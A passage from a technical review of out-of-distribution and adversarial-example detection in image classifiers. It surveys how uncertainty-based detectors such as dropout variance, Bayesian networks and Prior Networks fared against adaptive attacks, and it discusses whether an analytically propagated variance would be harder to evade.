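Much current work uses networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes two common near-distribution test sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 other classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. NINCO has 5,879 images that people checked to make sure they contain none of the training classes.

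In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder set from labelling errors in ImageNet. Its 655 images each had one of the 1,000 labels but show something else, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on each set. The table gives the best results for EVA02-L, a large image transformer, with the detection rate measured at a false positive rate of 5%.

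| Unfamiliar images | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 98.8% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 94.2% | 0.988 |
| NINCO (near) | 83.1% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard (near) | 66.9% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | 35.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector separately for each set. Even so, the detector they picked for the hardest set missed almost two thirds of the images in it.

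None of the 21 detectors uses a propagated variance. The density-propagation tests covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wieczorek and colleagues' method runs on an ImageNet network, but they evaluated it on selective prediction, and success there may not carry over to detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In *probly* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods on ImageNet, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images, although a single network held up better in selective prediction. Evidential networks, which are trained to output their own uncertainty in one pass, were among the worst.

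Results also vary a lot between networks. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, had an AUROC of 0.974 on iNaturalist in one ImageNet test in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), but only 0.558 on the same dataset in a test in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026). The choice of test images also affects the results. *ClusterMine* (2025) puts the overlap in content between ImageNet and Places, a popular test set of scenes, at about 60%, so a detector can score well on Places by rejecting images that it should accept. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) argues more generally that AUROC depends on the kind of shift tested as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure. A good result on clothing images is weak evidence of how well the same variance would do on NINCO.

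A weight variance might not even rise on these images. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the energy score by a sum of activations from late in the network, after capping extreme values. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this raised the average detection rate on four datasets from 42.5% to 71.6% at a 5% false positive rate. Using the standard deviation of the activations across the image instead gave 70.3%. A higher score means a more familiar image, so the multiplication should help only if familiar images tend to produce stronger activations.

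Propagated variance could miss unfamiliar images if they produce weaker activations, because uncertain last-layer weights add less to the logit variance when the squared activations are smaller. A few extreme activations could reverse this effect. For example, a single activation of 3 has a smaller sum than four activations of 1, but its square is 9, while their squares sum to 4. On the near-distribution task of telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over an existing method.

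Another reason for caution is that GradNorm, an existing detector, treats small gradients with respect to the network's weights as a sign of unfamiliarity, whereas a weight variance grows with the gradient. In one test in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), GradNorm's AUROC was 0.430 on SSB-hard and 0.356 on NINCO. Both are below 0.5, so unfamiliar images tended to have the larger gradients on that network, which is what a variance detector needs. But GradNorm was designed because the opposite happens on other networks, so a designer would have to check for each network whether unfamiliar inputs have larger or smaller gradients.

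A network may contain the information needed to recognise near-distribution images without that information being easy to use. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to written labels. One such model detected 94% of the images of unfamiliar objects when given the objects' correct names, compared with about 49% when given names that a language model predicted might be needed. According to Li and colleagues, only a few of an ordinary classifier's features help to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the classifier usually can't identify those features without examples of unfamiliar inputs. If a classifier gives an unfamiliar image the same last-layer features as a familiar one, the variance from uncertain last-layer weights will be the same for both.

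## Have uncertainty-based detectors withstood attackers who know about them?

Adaptive attacks have defeated nearly every detector that judges a single image by its uncertainty, and some early successes depended on weak attacks or programming errors. Attackers had to change images more to evade dropout variance than to evade most other detectors, but they still succeeded. USAD kept much of its power against an adaptive attack, but it tests batches of images. Most of the evidence concerns uncertainty estimated by sampling, so it is only indirect evidence about analytic variance.

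### Dropout variance in 2017

Feinman and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN for a detector that combined the sampled dropout variance with the density of nearby training images. They trained a small classifier on attacked examples to weight the two scores. The defender therefore had the attacks in advance, and none of them was designed to evade the detector.

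Later that year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including both of these scores. Some of their attackers didn't know that a detector existed, some knew its type and how the defender trained it but not its parameters, and some knew everything.

The dropout test ran each image through the network 30 times and added up the variances of the class probabilities. On MNIST, this sampled variance caught 96% of simple attacks (FGSM and a method that changes a few influential pixels), with a false positive rate below 1%. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 75% of the images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks used any knowledge of the detector.

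Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack mostly failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to the attack's use of a variance computed from class probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single setting could balance the variance against the attack's other goals.

They then looked for images that the network would misclassify in the same way across many dropout runs. The variance is small when every run gives the same wrong answer, so the attack didn't need to compute it. The attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

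Evading the detector did require larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average Euclidean size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68. This is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 13% of its range instead of 7%, and Carlini and Wagner describe the larger change as close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, the change grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but remained imperceptible. It is equivalent to changing each of the image's 3,072 colour values by about 2% of its range.

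Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner built attacks on a copy of the MNIST network trained on different data, and 90% of them also worked on the original. When they raised the average change to the images to 4.23, 98% worked. They saw this small benefit from hiding the parameters as a point in the detector's favour, because it meant that attacking with full knowledge was almost as hard as attacking without it. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken.

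The density score did much worse. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than their originals, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92.4%. The two groups used different versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Feinman and colleagues used one that limits the number of altered pixels, and it moved CIFAR-10 images by an average Euclidean distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used one that minimises Euclidean distance, and it moved the images by only about 0.2. Some of the early evidence that adversarial images lie outside the region of natural images may therefore reflect unusually large changes.

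The same experiments suggest why MNIST can make a detector look better than it is. The pixels along the border of an MNIST digit are almost always black, and ordinary attacks lighten them slightly. A detector based on weight uncertainty could respond to this lightening, but an attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner looked for a similar difference on CIFAR-10 and found none.

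### A positive result and the errors behind it

After the 2017 attack, it was unclear whether uncertainty is a poor warning sign or dropout just measures it badly. Smith and Gal favoured the second explanation. They wrote that dropout alone was not a very convincing defence, since attacks on it could still succeed with imperceptible changes, but they expected networks with better uncertainty estimates to become harder to fool as a side effect. Their main evidence from realistic images was the AUROC of 0.728 for detecting BIM attacks on photographs of cats and dogs, using mutual information estimated from 20 dropout runs.

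Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind that result and found three errors:

- The legitimate images in the test included some with added random noise. The code mistakenly cut the pixel values of these images, which ran up to 255, down to the range from 0 to 1. This erased most of the content and made the noisy images look alike. The network was very certain about them, so the detector could accept them easily.
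- The network normalised its activations with statistics from the current batch instead of the stored ones. Because clean, noisy and attacked images arrived in separate batches, the statistics could reveal which kind of image a batch contained.
- The attack applied the softmax twice, which weakened it.

In a two-class example where the network gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a second softmax turns them into 0.73 and 0.27. The attack then follows the gradient of a much flatter function than the one it is supposed to attack.

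After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. A working detector would remove the attacked images early, so accuracy should rise. Instead, it stayed about level under the weakest attack and fell under stronger ones. Mutual information did no better than the entropy of the average prediction. They don't report a corrected AUROC to compare with 0.728, but the detector was no better than random rejection, since accuracy didn't rise.

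The same review covered several claims that Bayesian networks keep the correct label under attack. Carbone and colleagues in 2020, and Bortolussi and colleagues in 2022, reported 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% for one trained with Bayes by Backprop. Feng and colleagues measured 2.2% and 0.07%, respectively. The original tests suffered from gradient masking. The logits were so large that many gradients were exactly zero, so the attack could not use them to decide how to change the input.

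### Four kinds of Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks to test whether a better weight distribution would help. They compared dropout, Bayes by Backprop, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and function-space variational inference, a recent method that works with the distribution of functions the random weights produce. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should come closest to the exact Bayesian distribution, but they could use it only on a network with about 100,000 weights.

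Each test set was half clean and half attacked. The detector rejected the most uncertain images first, and Feng and colleagues averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. They give the possible range of this average as 12.5% to 87.5%, which treats the accuracy curve as straight lines. It is actually curved. If the network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, a perfect detector leaves an accuracy of 0.5/(1 − r) after rejecting a share r of the images, up to r = 0.5, and 100% after that. The average is then

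$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr+0.5=0.5\ln 2+0.5\approx 0.85.$$

A detector that rejects every clean image first gets about 15%, and random rejection gets 50%.

The table gives this average in percent. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the range on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the "PGD, then uncertainty" columns, the attack first changed the label and then lowered the uncertainty. The score is the entropy of the prediction averaged over sampled weights.

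| Training method | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: PGD | MNIST: PGD, then uncertainty | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: PGD, then uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | – | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Function-space inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

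All the detectors seem to work against FGSM. Some of their averages exceed 85%, because FGSM left some labels correct. Rawat and colleagues reported good detection with four Bayesian methods in 2017, but according to Feng and colleagues, Rawat's group tested only FGSM on MNIST, a setting in which this table's results also look encouraging.

PGD reversed the result for three of the four methods, even though it targeted only the label. The networks were more certain about most attacked images than about clean ones, so the detector rejected the clean ones first. Attacking the uncertainty as well made a large further difference only on MNIST, for Bayes by Backprop and function-space inference. For dropout on MNIST, it made the attack slightly easier to detect.

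The detector based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the partial exception. On MNIST it stayed better than random, at 60.2% under the strongest attack. On Fashion-MNIST it fell to 47.7% under PGD and 41.3% when the attack also targeted the uncertainty, though it still did better than the other three methods. Smith and Gal were partly right that a better weight distribution helps, but it didn't help enough, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold in a large network.

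These results are limited as evidence about a variance detector for two reasons. First, entropy is a different score from variance, especially variance measured at the logits, which can be high even when the prediction is confident. Second, the attacks used standard perturbation sizes, which are plainly visible on MNIST, and Feng and colleagues leave the effect of smaller perturbations on detection to future work.

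### Unfamiliar inputs in disguise

Feng and colleagues also tested an attack that altered only out-of-distribution images, to make the network more certain about them. Each test set was half in-distribution images, such as digits, and half out-of-distribution images, such as clothing. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% on MNIST, close to the maximum. Under PGD, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell to 47.2%, dropout to 20.0%, Bayes by Backprop to 18.0% and function-space inference to 15.5%. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and house numbers as the out-of-distribution set, the three methods tested all scored about 15.3%, the worst possible result.

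At that score, the detector rejects essentially every ordinary image before it rejects any house number. The attacker did not alter the ordinary images. They are rejected first only because the test rejects a set share of the inputs, starting with the most uncertain, and the house numbers had become the most certain. A detector with a fixed threshold would flag no more ordinary images than before, but it would let the altered house numbers through.

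In the CIFAR-10 test, the one-step attack FGSM lowered the scores only slightly, from 78 to 81% without an attack to 73 to 78%, so a defender who tried only FGSM would have missed the problem.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Attackers had already targeted uncertainty in other kinds of Bayesian model. Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues (2018) with the first such attack on a Bayesian detector. The attack targeted Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between an input and the training examples. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023), its goal was a wrong answer with more than 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than for the original input.

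Ledda and colleagues considered an attacker who wants only to corrupt the model's uncertainty, whether or not the label is right. Lowering the uncertainty could persuade a doctor to trust a poor tumour outline, while raising it could give the doctor too many cases to recheck. Their experiments covered attacks that lower uncertainty, with changes of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images.

The most effective attack on networks with dropout pushed all the dropout runs towards the class that the network already favoured, rather than minimising the sampled variance directly. This works because the runs' outputs can vary only a little when they all predict the same class with high confidence.

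An attack that had to produce a wrong label as well as lower the variance was less efficient at first, because the variance rose before it fell, as Krueger and colleagues had described. Such an attack therefore needs a larger change to the input than one that only lowers the variance.

Ensembles did worse than dropout. Both started from similar levels of uncertainty, but an attack of 8/255 reduced the variance among five separately trained networks to around 0.000001, compared with around 0.0001 for dropout. Smith and Gal had suggested combining several dropout networks to remove regions of false confidence. The ensemble that Ledda and colleagues attacked differed slightly from that proposal because its members used no dropout at test time. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust.

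They also attacked DUQ, a method that needs only one ordinary pass. DUQ measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre and treats a large distance as uncertainty. Moving the features towards the centre of a wrong class both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker doesn't have to trade one goal against the other. This can make a detector easy to attack, though DUQ's score is neither a sampled nor a propagated variance.

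On a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images, small changes quickly made DUQ's uncertainty less useful, but allowing larger changes did not make it useless. Ledda and colleagues suggest that DUQ may keep unfamiliar images away from the class centres. A simpler explanation is that the attack may have been unable to make the larger changes. It took ten steps of 0.001, so if it started from the original image, it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, even when 8/255 was permitted.

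In image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the sampled variance was hardest to lower along the edges of objects. An attack that made the network label the whole image as background avoided this problem, because a uniform set of labels has no edges. Most of the uncertainty in Postels and colleagues' analytic and sampled maps was also at edges, so the same attack might be worth testing on propagated variance.

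### Raising uncertainty is easier than lowering it

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST, then tested it on digits and on images of the letters A to J. One attack raised the entropy of the network's predictions for digits, and another lowered it for letters. Both attacks used sampled predictions.

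Changes with a Euclidean size of 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits so much that the network was almost useless for telling digits from letters. Spread evenly over the image, such a change moves each pixel by less than 2% of its range. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but changes of the same size still nearly removed the difference between the two groups.

The asymmetry probably arises because an attacker can raise entropy by moving an image to the nearest boundary between classes, which is often close, but has to move the image well inside one class to lower it. That would also explain why Feng and colleagues could lower uncertainty so thoroughly on MNIST, where their limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a Euclidean change of up to 8.4, about 17 times as large.

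Raised uncertainty causes a detector to give false alarms. An attacker who can trigger them easily could overwhelm the people reviewing flagged images, or lead the operator to raise the threshold, which would let more real attacks through. Robustness tests that measure only missed attacks don't cover this risk.

Arce and colleagues also attacked a model whose variance has an exact formula. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise, the predictive variance is $x^\top Sx+\sigma^2$, where S is again the covariance of the weights and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The attacker can change only the first term. With several hundred training examples, that term is tiny, so the attacker can change the variance only slightly. With only ten, the attack could raise the variance, mostly by moving inputs away from the training data, but an input in the middle of the data needed a large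 move before its variance changed much. The attack raised an analytic variance in a linear model, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to lower one in a deep network.

Keeping the model and training data secret gave limited protection in their other tests. They attacked a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, trying to change both its average prediction and its uncertainty. Attacks built using a different network architecture, a third of the data or only the seven most informative measurements worked about as well as attacks built with full knowledge. Only attacks limited to the seven least informative measurements did much worse.

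### Adversarial training as a defence

Feng and colleagues note that, after nearly a decade of research, adversarial training is the only defence that has remained robust in practice against attacks of standard size. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), by Ledda and colleagues, examines whether adversarial training also protects the uncertainty estimate. The study measures an image's "uncertainty span", the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce within a given limit.

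The theoretical part considers two classes and unlimited training data. Suppose an input truly belongs to class A with probability z, and an attacker can shift the network's probability by up to β. Ordinary training leads to a predicted probability of z. Adversarial training leads to

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1),$$

which is closer to 0.5. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the network learns to predict 0.82. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47, so adversarial training makes the network less confident on purpose.

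Ledda and colleagues argue that this helps against both attacks that raise the entropy and attacks that lower it. With two classes, the entropy is highest exactly on the decision boundary, so if a network's labels are hard to change, its entropy is also hard to push to the maximum. An attacker trying to lower the entropy to a target value has further to go because the entropy starts higher.

The argument about raising entropy is the more convincing of the two. A higher starting entropy doesn't by itself limit how far an attacker can lower it. Legitimate images would also have higher entropy, so the threshold would have to rise to keep the false positive rate constant, and the attacker would then not have to lower the entropy as much.

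Ledda and colleagues tested 15 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks of size 8/255, and eight on ImageNet with attacks of size 4/255. They conclude that training against ordinary adversarial examples also makes uncertainty more reliable under attack, without a separate defence. But the networks had fixed weights, and uncertainty was measured as the entropy of a single prediction. Their theory also leaves out uncertainty from limited data, which a weight variance is supposed to capture.

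Feng and colleagues report that adversarially trained Bayesian networks are hard to find. They cite a 2019 re-examination of one well-known example, which found that the network's robustness fell significantly when the attack averaged gradients over the random weights. They add that such methods usually change the training objective so that it no longer approximates the Bayesian weight distribution. A defender might gain robustness this way but would have to check again what the variance means.

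### The case for Prior Networks

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) makes the most optimistic claim about informed attackers. Like Gast and Roth's network, a Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, but it learns the distribution's width directly instead of deriving it from a propagated variance. The uncertainty follows from a formula, so it requires no sampling.

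The network produces one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. Their sum $\alpha_0$ determines how certain the network is, and $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ is the probability of class c. For example, the outputs (90, 5, 5) and (18, 1, 1) both give the first class a probability of 0.9. The variance of that probability is $0.9\times0.1/(\alpha_0+1)$, which is 0.0009 in the first case and 0.0043 in the second. Two images can therefore get the same label and confidence but different uncertainty.

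During training, the network learns to give a narrow distribution around the correct class for familiar images, and for unfamiliar images a flat distribution, in which every set of class probabilities is equally likely. If the familiar images come from CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar ones might come from CIFAR-100. Dropout offers no comparable way to specify how the network should behave on unfamiliar images.

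Malinin and Gales argue that training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images makes evasion difficult. An attacker has to change the label while keeping the uncertainty as low as it would be for an ordinary image, which means finding an image outside the familiar region where the network did not learn to be uncertain. The strength of the argument depends on how well the unfamiliar training images represent those an attacker might produce. Photographs of other objects may teach the network little about a familiar photograph with a faint adversarial pattern.

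Malinin and Gales also proposed a stricter measure of attack success, the joint success rate, which counts only attacks that both change the label and escape detection. If an attack changes the label of 60 images out of 100 and the detector misses 20 of those, the detector has missed a third of the label-changing attacks, but the joint success rate is 20%. The measure therefore credits a defence for preventing attacks as well as for detecting them. Malinin and Gales report the rate at the threshold where it equals the false positive rate, so a joint success rate of 20% would come with false alarms on 20% of legitimate images. A practical detector would need a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, which would let more attacks through.

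By this measure, Prior Networks did significantly better than dropout and ordinary networks against a range of attacks. Malinin and Gales found it very difficult to evade detection even with full knowledge of the detector, and their attempts without access to the model failed entirely.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the attack may be flawed. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout variance also looked like a success for the defence. Feng and colleagues cite another reason for caution. Tramèr showed in 2022 that a sufficiently good detector could be turned into a robust classifier, although the conversion would take an impractical amount of computation. Claiming to have solved detection is therefore almost as ambitious as claiming to have solved robust classification.

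Later evidence also counts against Prior Networks. In 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked models with Dirichlet outputs, the family that includes Prior Networks. Feng and colleagues report that these attacks broke the models' ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales's argument depends on that ability because they treat adversarial examples as one kind of unfamiliar input, although recognising unfamiliar inputs is a different task from catching an adversarial example with a wrong label.

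## Is an analytic variance harder to evade than a sampled one?

An analytic variance is probably not harder to evade than a sampled one, because an attacker can compute it exactly, usually along with its gradient, and doesn't have to deal with a score that changes from run to run. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on a detector that uses a propagated variance. The closest published attack is on a Gaussian process, a different kind of model whose variance also comes from a formula.

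### What randomness adds to a defence

Dropout variance was the hardest to evade of the ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that randomness can force an attacker to make larger changes to the input, and they considered it the most promising direction for future work.

Part of the benefit of sampling could come from its noise. If an attacker brings an image's sampled variance just below the threshold, the detector may still flag the image on the next run. With an analytic variance, an image that passes once passes every time, so a white-box attacker can check that it passes before sending it.

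Carlini and Wagner instead attribute most of the difficulty to the attacker having to fool many slightly different networks at once, since dropout variance is low only if many dropout patterns give nearly the same output. On CIFAR-10, attacks that carry over between networks need changes about four times as large as those that don't. An accurate analytic variance would keep this advantage over the attacker, because it too is low only when most settings of the weights give nearly the same output.

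An analytic variance is an approximation, and an attacker can search for images on which it is too low. For example, the delta method assigns zero output variance to a ReLU unit whose mean input is just below zero, although that input may be positive almost half the time. An attacker who pushes many units just below zero could lower the computed variance while the true variance stays high, a weakness that sampling doesn't have.

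An analytic score also tends to reduce the computation needed for each attack step. Sheikholeslami and colleagues estimated the variance in their adaptive attack by averaging over repeated random runs. For example, a 40-step attack with 50 runs per step needs 2,000 runs. If an analytic pass takes as much computation as three ordinary runs, the same attack needs the equivalent of 120 runs. exVDP doesn't have this advantage because one pass takes about as long as 60 ordinary ones.

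Ledda and colleagues make a similar argument about deterministic uncertainty scores. They expect crafting the image to be "quite easy" unless the network has had adversarial training, because the attacker has to consider only one setting of the weights. Their example is DUQ, whose score is a distance rather than a variance.

Some recent evidence suggests that varying a network's weights can hinder an attacker. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence in which one network generates the weights of an object detector. The attackers designed patches to hide an object, then added a penalty on the variance of the detector's output across a set of generated weights. None of the six penalty strengths they tried made the attack stronger. That variance came from an ensemble, so the result gives no reason to expect that an analytic variance would be as hard to evade.

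### Following the gradient of a formula

An adaptive attack on a propagated variance v could search the permitted range of changes for the image x′ that maximises

$$L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;v(x')-\tau\bigr),$$

where L is the classification loss, τ is the alarm threshold and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty disappears once the variance is below the threshold, so the attack doesn't waste effort lowering it further. Zhou and colleagues attacked USAD with an objective of the same general kind.

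This attack needs the gradient of the variance v with respect to the pixels. Dera and colleagues train density-propagation networks by backpropagating through the output covariance, and the same software can compute this gradient.

A simple version of the attack could still fail. Carlini and Wagner blamed the failure of their first attack on the scale of a variance computed from class probabilities. An analytic variance of softmax outputs has the same problem, but an attacker could penalise the logarithm of the variance rather than the variance itself.

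The gradient can also be zero. If the weights are fixed and the network uses ReLU, the delta method gives a logit variance that depends only on which units are on. The variance stays constant until a unit switches, so its gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. An attacker can use the gradient of the exact moments instead. In the earlier worked example with output s − 2d, the exact variance falls smoothly as x₁ decreases, while the delta-method variance stays constant and then drops suddenly. Following the exact variance down therefore leads to an input that passes the delta-method detector.

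A defender who tried only the zero gradient would see the attack fail and might mistake this gradient masking for robustness. The exVDP network should be less prone to gradient masking, because its weights are random and its variance changes with the pixel values even when no unit switches.

### The closest published attacks

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds on Gaussian processes rejected adversarial examples in many settings. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, attacked the uncertainty as well, searching for the smallest change to an input that gives a confident wrong answer without raising the uncertainty. They chose a Gaussian process because its uncertainty is smoother than that of a Bayesian neural network, which makes the search easier.

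The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped at about 94.8% instead of the intended 95%. Keeping the uncertainty down required little or no increase in the size of the change to the input. For telling 1s from 9s on MNIST, the average change was 0.053 with or without the uncertainty constraint. For 3s and 8s it rose from 0.029 to 0.030, and for spam emails from 0.006 to 0.008. These were small two-class problems with 750 training examples, so the increase could be quite different in a deep network.

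Many of the same inputs also fooled a separately trained Bayesian neural network, and its sampled variance was often low on those it misclassified. An attacker can therefore use a smooth analytic model to prepare attacks on a sampled detector, which also weakens the case for sampling as a defence.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds of network with Dirichlet outputs, including Prior Networks. None could reliably detect PGD attacks, even though these attacks targeted only the label. In one example, altered versions of a frog image were labeled "deer" or "bird" with about as much certainty as the original, or more. Two of the networks did better against FGSM. None of the four propagates a variance, but the result shows that being deterministic doesn't by itself protect a score from evasion.

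*Learning to Verify* (2026) compared detectors on three image datasets by attacking each detector with attacks that targeted its own score. These attacks bypassed detectors based on confidence or features much more often than they did the paper's own detector. Sampled and analytic variance could be compared in the same way, since an attack designed for one score may be a weak test of another.

### How much might evasion cost?

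An invented example shows how an attacker can trade a slightly larger change for a lower variance. A classifier has two inputs and the logit x₁ + x₂, and it chooses class A if the logit is positive and class B if it is negative. Both weights have a mean of 1. The training data determined the weight on x₁ fairly well, leaving a variance of 0.1, but left the weight on x₂ with a variance of 1. The variance of the logit is then

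$$v=0.1\,x_1^2+x_2^2.$$

The clean input is (2, 0), which has a variance of 0.4, and the alarm sounds above 0.5.

| Input | How the attacker chose it | Length of change | Logit | Variance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Clean input | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | No |
| (1, −1) | Shortest change to the boundary | 1.414 | 0 | 1.10 | Yes |
| (0.67, −0.67) | Shortest change to the boundary without an alarm | 1.487 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
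| (0, −2) | Shortest change to a logit of −2 | 2.83 | −2 | 4.00 | Yes |
| (−1.47, −0.53) | Shortest change to a logit of −2 without an alarm | 3.51 | −2 | 0.50 | No |

The shortest route to the boundary changes both inputs by the same amount. This triggers the alarm because moving x₂ away from zero lets its uncertain weight add variance. The attacker can avoid this by changing x₁ more than x₂. On the boundary x₂ equals −x₁, so the variance is 1.1x₁², which falls to 0.5 at x₁ = 0.674. The route to that point is only 5% longer than the shortest one, and a tiny further step flips the label. An attacker who wants a wrong answer as far from the boundary as the clean input needs a 24% larger change with the detector than without it.

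If the detector estimates the variance from 50 Gaussian draws, an attacker who stops at a true variance of 0.5 would trigger the alarm about half the time. To pass 98% of the time, the attacker has to lower the true variance to about 0.34, which takes a change of length 1.55, or 9% more than with no detector. But sampling noise would also make the clean input trigger the alarm about 11% of the time. Raising the threshold to prevent this would reduce the extra change the attacker needs.

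The percentages depend entirely on the invented numbers. If both weights had a variance of 1, the clean input would have a variance of 4 and the shortest attack would end at 2, so the attacker would lower the variance without trying to. A deep network has a curved boundary and thousands of inputs, which give an attacker more ways to avoid regions of high variance, but the variance could be high along every nearby part of the boundary. Finding the best attack is trivial in this example, but a search on a deep network could miss it. We can't infer from the example whether evading a real detector would take 5% more change or five times as much.

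### Testing for gradient masking

Dera and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing white-box with black-box attacks. Masked gradients would hinder only the white-box attacker, so lower accuracy under black-box attacks than under white-box ones would suggest masking.

They found that white-box attacks lowered accuracy more than black-box attacks in nearly every test, the opposite of what gradient masking would produce. On CIFAR-10, the 11-layer exVDP network was 69.7% accurate under the strongest white-box PGD attack and 88.5% accurate under the black-box version. The exception was the density-propagation ResNet under the strongest FGSM attack, where accuracy was 79.1% for white-box and 79.0% for black-box, a difference too small to mean much. They concluded that their networks don't mask gradients.

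A defence should pass this test, but passing shows only that the white-box attack was stronger than one particular black-box attack. Suppose the best possible attack would reduce a network's accuracy to 20%. A white-box attack hampered by poor gradients might reduce it to 70%, and a weak black-box attack to 89%. The network would pass, even though its gradients hid most of its weakness.

The black-box attack in these experiments was probably weak. Dera and colleagues created the adversarial images on a network with the same architecture but without density propagation, then tested them on the defended network. If the two networks respond differently to small changes, many images that fool the first will not fool the second. A better test would use an attack that repeatedly queries the defended network itself, such as the Square attack, which uses random search instead of gradients.

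The white-box attack may also have been weak. Dera and colleagues report a PGD step size of 1, and the largest permitted change in the strongest test was about 0.033. If both numbers are on the same scale, every step crossed the whole permitted range, as in the group's BIM tests on recurrent networks. Tests with smaller steps and several random starting points would help rule out a weak attack.

Even a perfect version of this check would leave the detector untested, because all of these attacks tried only to change the label. An attack could have an accurate gradient for the label and a useless one for the variance, as in the ReLU example. A defender has to test whether an attack can change the label while keeping the variance low.

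### From robust detection to robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives another reason to doubt strong claims about any detector. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

The detector counts as robust on an image x if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The new classifier works as follows:

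1. It runs the detector on the image it receives. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search must find an accepted image, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

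The search in step 2 is difficult because, for a deep network, it is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and it doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. Tramèr argues that it is still informative, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Heavy computation at test time might help more than people expect.

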